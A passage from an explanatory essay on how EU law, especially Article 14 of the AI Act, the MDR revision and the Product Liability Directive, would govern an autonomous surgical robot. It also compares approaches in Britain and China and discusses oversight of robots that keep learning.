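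The move may still happen through the MDR revision proposed by the European Commission (2025). Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make device law the primary framework. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a position that supports removing duplicate AI requirements. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to write AI rules tailored to devices. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

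The committee's vote doesn't change the law. The full Parliament planned to vote between 14 and 17 December, and it must then negotiate with the Council. In a progress report, the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded broad support among governments for the proposal but expected more work before they could agree on a position.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned after the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. When the EU moved machinery to Section B, it required replacement rules to apply by 2 August 2028, when the original duties would have started. Without a similar deadline, devices could be covered by neither set of rules for a time.

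Smaller changes may come sooner. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which parts of the AI Act device makers can skip because product law already protects patients at least as well.

The revision would also loosen the MDR itself. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the revision would replace five-year certificates with continuing reviews, reduce audits to one every two years and accept more bench and computer studies as evidence. For a VLA robot, the greater reliance on computer studies is the most worrying change because current surgical simulators are limited.

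### Article 14 and a robot about to cut

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppose the robot has placed its clips and opened its scissors around a duct while the surgeon watches with hands off the controls.

Under Article 14, the surgeon must be able to understand the robot's abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. The manufacturer would have to explain, for example, that the policy can't detect tearing tissue or that it performs worse when the duct and artery have swapped positions. But the article doesn't specify how many anomalies the surgeon must catch or how quickly, so a long manual might be enough to comply.

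The surgeon must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. This safeguard is weak, because a surgeon can know about the bias and still approve a wrong cut. A short training module might satisfy this requirement. The Omnibus also softened the AI Act's general duty on staff training, so manufacturers and hospitals must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

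Another clause of Article 14 requires that the surgeon can correctly interpret the system's output. A VLA outputs a list of small movements, which no surgeon could read in time. A line on the screen showing where the scissors will close would be much more useful. The clause mentions only available interpretation tools, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer has to create one if none exists.

Under Article 14, the surgeon must be able to decide not to use the robot, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The surgeon can easily refuse a cut while the blades are open, but nobody can reverse it once they have closed. The clause therefore protects the patient only if the robot pauses before cutting, which Article 14 doesn't explicitly require.

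Finally, the surgeon must be able to intervene or press a stop button that brings the robot to a halt "in a safe state". Which state is safe depends on what the instruments are doing at that moment. Open scissors can usually stay where they are, but half-closed ones may already have cut part of the duct, and another instrument may be pulling on the tissue. Article 14 also sets no limit on how far the instrument may travel before it stops. In the earlier example, it travelled 6 mm.

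Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a notified body could demand more from a robot that cuts than from one that holds a camera. The manufacturer can build the safeguards into the robot or leave some to the hospital, which has to appoint competent and trained supervisors. These rules don't forbid a hospital from having one surgeon supervise robots operating on three patients at once. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match.

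The AI Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must declare, but it sets no minimum. Harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply, could supply the missing tests. Delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement to 2028. For this robot, a standard could include tests like these, with purely illustrative numbers:

| Requirement | Possible test |
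|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Surgeons notice at least 95 of 100 staged faults before any injury |
| Resist over-reliance | Surgeons reject at least 95% of deliberately wrong cutting positions |
| Interpret the output | Surgeons can mark where the robot is about to cut, to within 2 mm |
| Override | The surgeon can cancel the cut until the blades touch the duct |
| Stop safely | The instrument moves less than 1 mm after the surgeon presses stop, and tension on the tissue doesn't rise |

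Without tests like these, two notified bodies could examine the same robot and reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

### A base model from another company

A company that sells a robot under its own name is responsible for the robot's compliance with the AI Act, even if it bought the base model from a supplier. It has to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and monitor the robot after sale. A contract with the supplier can't transfer these duties.

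Since August 2025, the AI Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose AI models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report incidents.

However, a robot model might not count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines use two criteria, a rough threshold of 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. A model that outputs only movements would probably not meet them, though the vision-language model inside it might.

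The European Union's Omnibus strengthened a separate duty for a robot maker and any company that supplies a model for the robot to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. Publicly available open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A robot maker could therefore be entitled to less help with an open-source model that outputs only movements than with an open-source language model, even though the movement model controls the robot's scissors more directly.

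Under another rule, when a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be converted to high-risk use, and a supplier worried about surgical injuries would have good reason to do so. The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

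### A claim under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose a hospital buys a new robot in 2029. During a planned gallbladder removal, the robot cuts the main bile duct, and the surgeon presses stop too late. The patient claims €400,000 from the manufacturer. The case might go like this:

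1. The patient presents enough evidence, such as the operation notes and a statement from the surgeon, to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, including recordings and test results, while protecting its trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if there was an obvious malfunction. Neither is easy to show here. Article 14 has no measurable limit for the robot to exceed, and the manufacturer can point out that every component worked and that surgeons sometimes cut the wrong duct too.
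3. The patient can still win if technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that a defect was likely. Her expert runs the stored images through the same policy, which chooses the main bile duct in 9 of 10 runs. The court presumes a defect and, because this injury is typical of such a defect, also presumes that the defect caused it.
4. The manufacturer tries to rebut these presumptions. It may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that member states can exclude. Its own records of similar errors in testing would badly weaken that argument.

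The surgeon's slow reaction wouldn't reduce the patient's compensation from the manufacturer. If the court found the surgeon 30% responsible, the manufacturer would still owe the full €400,000, and could try to recover €120,000 from the surgeon or the hospital under national law. The patient could also sue the supplier of a defective base model. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds such software into its product remains liable for it.

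The biggest practical weakness is that evidence may be missing when a patient sues. Patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months. The logs also don't have to include the full video, and without the images the patient's expert couldn't reproduce the robot's decision.

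The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Negligence claims against surgeons and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Britain and China

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats a robot's AI as part of the medical device, so manufacturers address supervision mainly through general requirements on risk and usability. The agency has worked with companies in a test scheme, the AI Airlock, to find problems that its current rules don't handle well. In 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

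*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* praises the MHRA's work with the FDA and Health Canada to align their rules. It also notes criticism that neither Britain's Yellow Card system for reporting problems nor the FDA's MAUDE database adequately captures failures specific to AI.

China's National Medical Products Administration generally puts surgical robots in its highest risk class and has guidance on reviewing AI devices. It doesn't seem to have published specific rules for robots that operate autonomously, so it is hard to tell what evidence MedBot would need to use its system on patients.

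### Regulating a robot that keeps learning

Regulators normally approve a fixed version of a device. King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026) argues that this suits adaptive AI poorly, because the system can change after approval. The university's researchers imagine robots that keep learning on the hospital's own hardware and adjust to different surgeons and patients. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, they propose several reforms:

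- Manufacturers would follow standard protocols for updates, validation tests and the patients covered.
- Regulators would make spot checks to confirm that performance hasn't fallen.
- Audit trails and automatic checks for declining performance would be mandatory.
- Injury databases would have categories for AI problems, such as unstable algorithms and security weaknesses.
- Regulators would reconsider the risk class of more autonomous robots, and standards bodies would write more rules specifically for surgical robots.

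Better audit trails and reporting categories would help even if a robot never learned after sale. Small spot checks can easily miss a serious decline. If a policy's failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a check of 50 runs would still have a 36% chance of showing no failures (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The check would be much better at detecting a larger increase, since a policy that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 0.5% chance of showing no failures.

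Automatic checks can detect that a new camera produces unfamiliar images, but they can't determine whether a clip is in the right place unless someone supplies the correct answer. Learning separately at each hospital would make this problem worse, because if 100 hospitals each had their own version of the policy, 1,000 operations would provide only about ten per version.

The researchers also suggest that studies of existing patient records, with computer-generated comparison groups, could partly replace randomised trials. Such studies would be faster and cheaper, but surgeons would probably choose easier patients for the robot, and records rarely contain everything that influenced the choice. A randomised trial like ROBODOC's avoids this problem.

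The case for allowing updates is still strong, since a frozen policy can also get worse as cameras and instruments change. The AI Act already lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its first assessment and make them without a second assessment, much like the FDA's change control plans. Instead of letting robots learn continuously, a manufacturer could more safely collect data from all hospitals, train and test one new version, and release it to a few hospitals first. The robots would adapt more slowly, but everyone would know which version was used in each operation.
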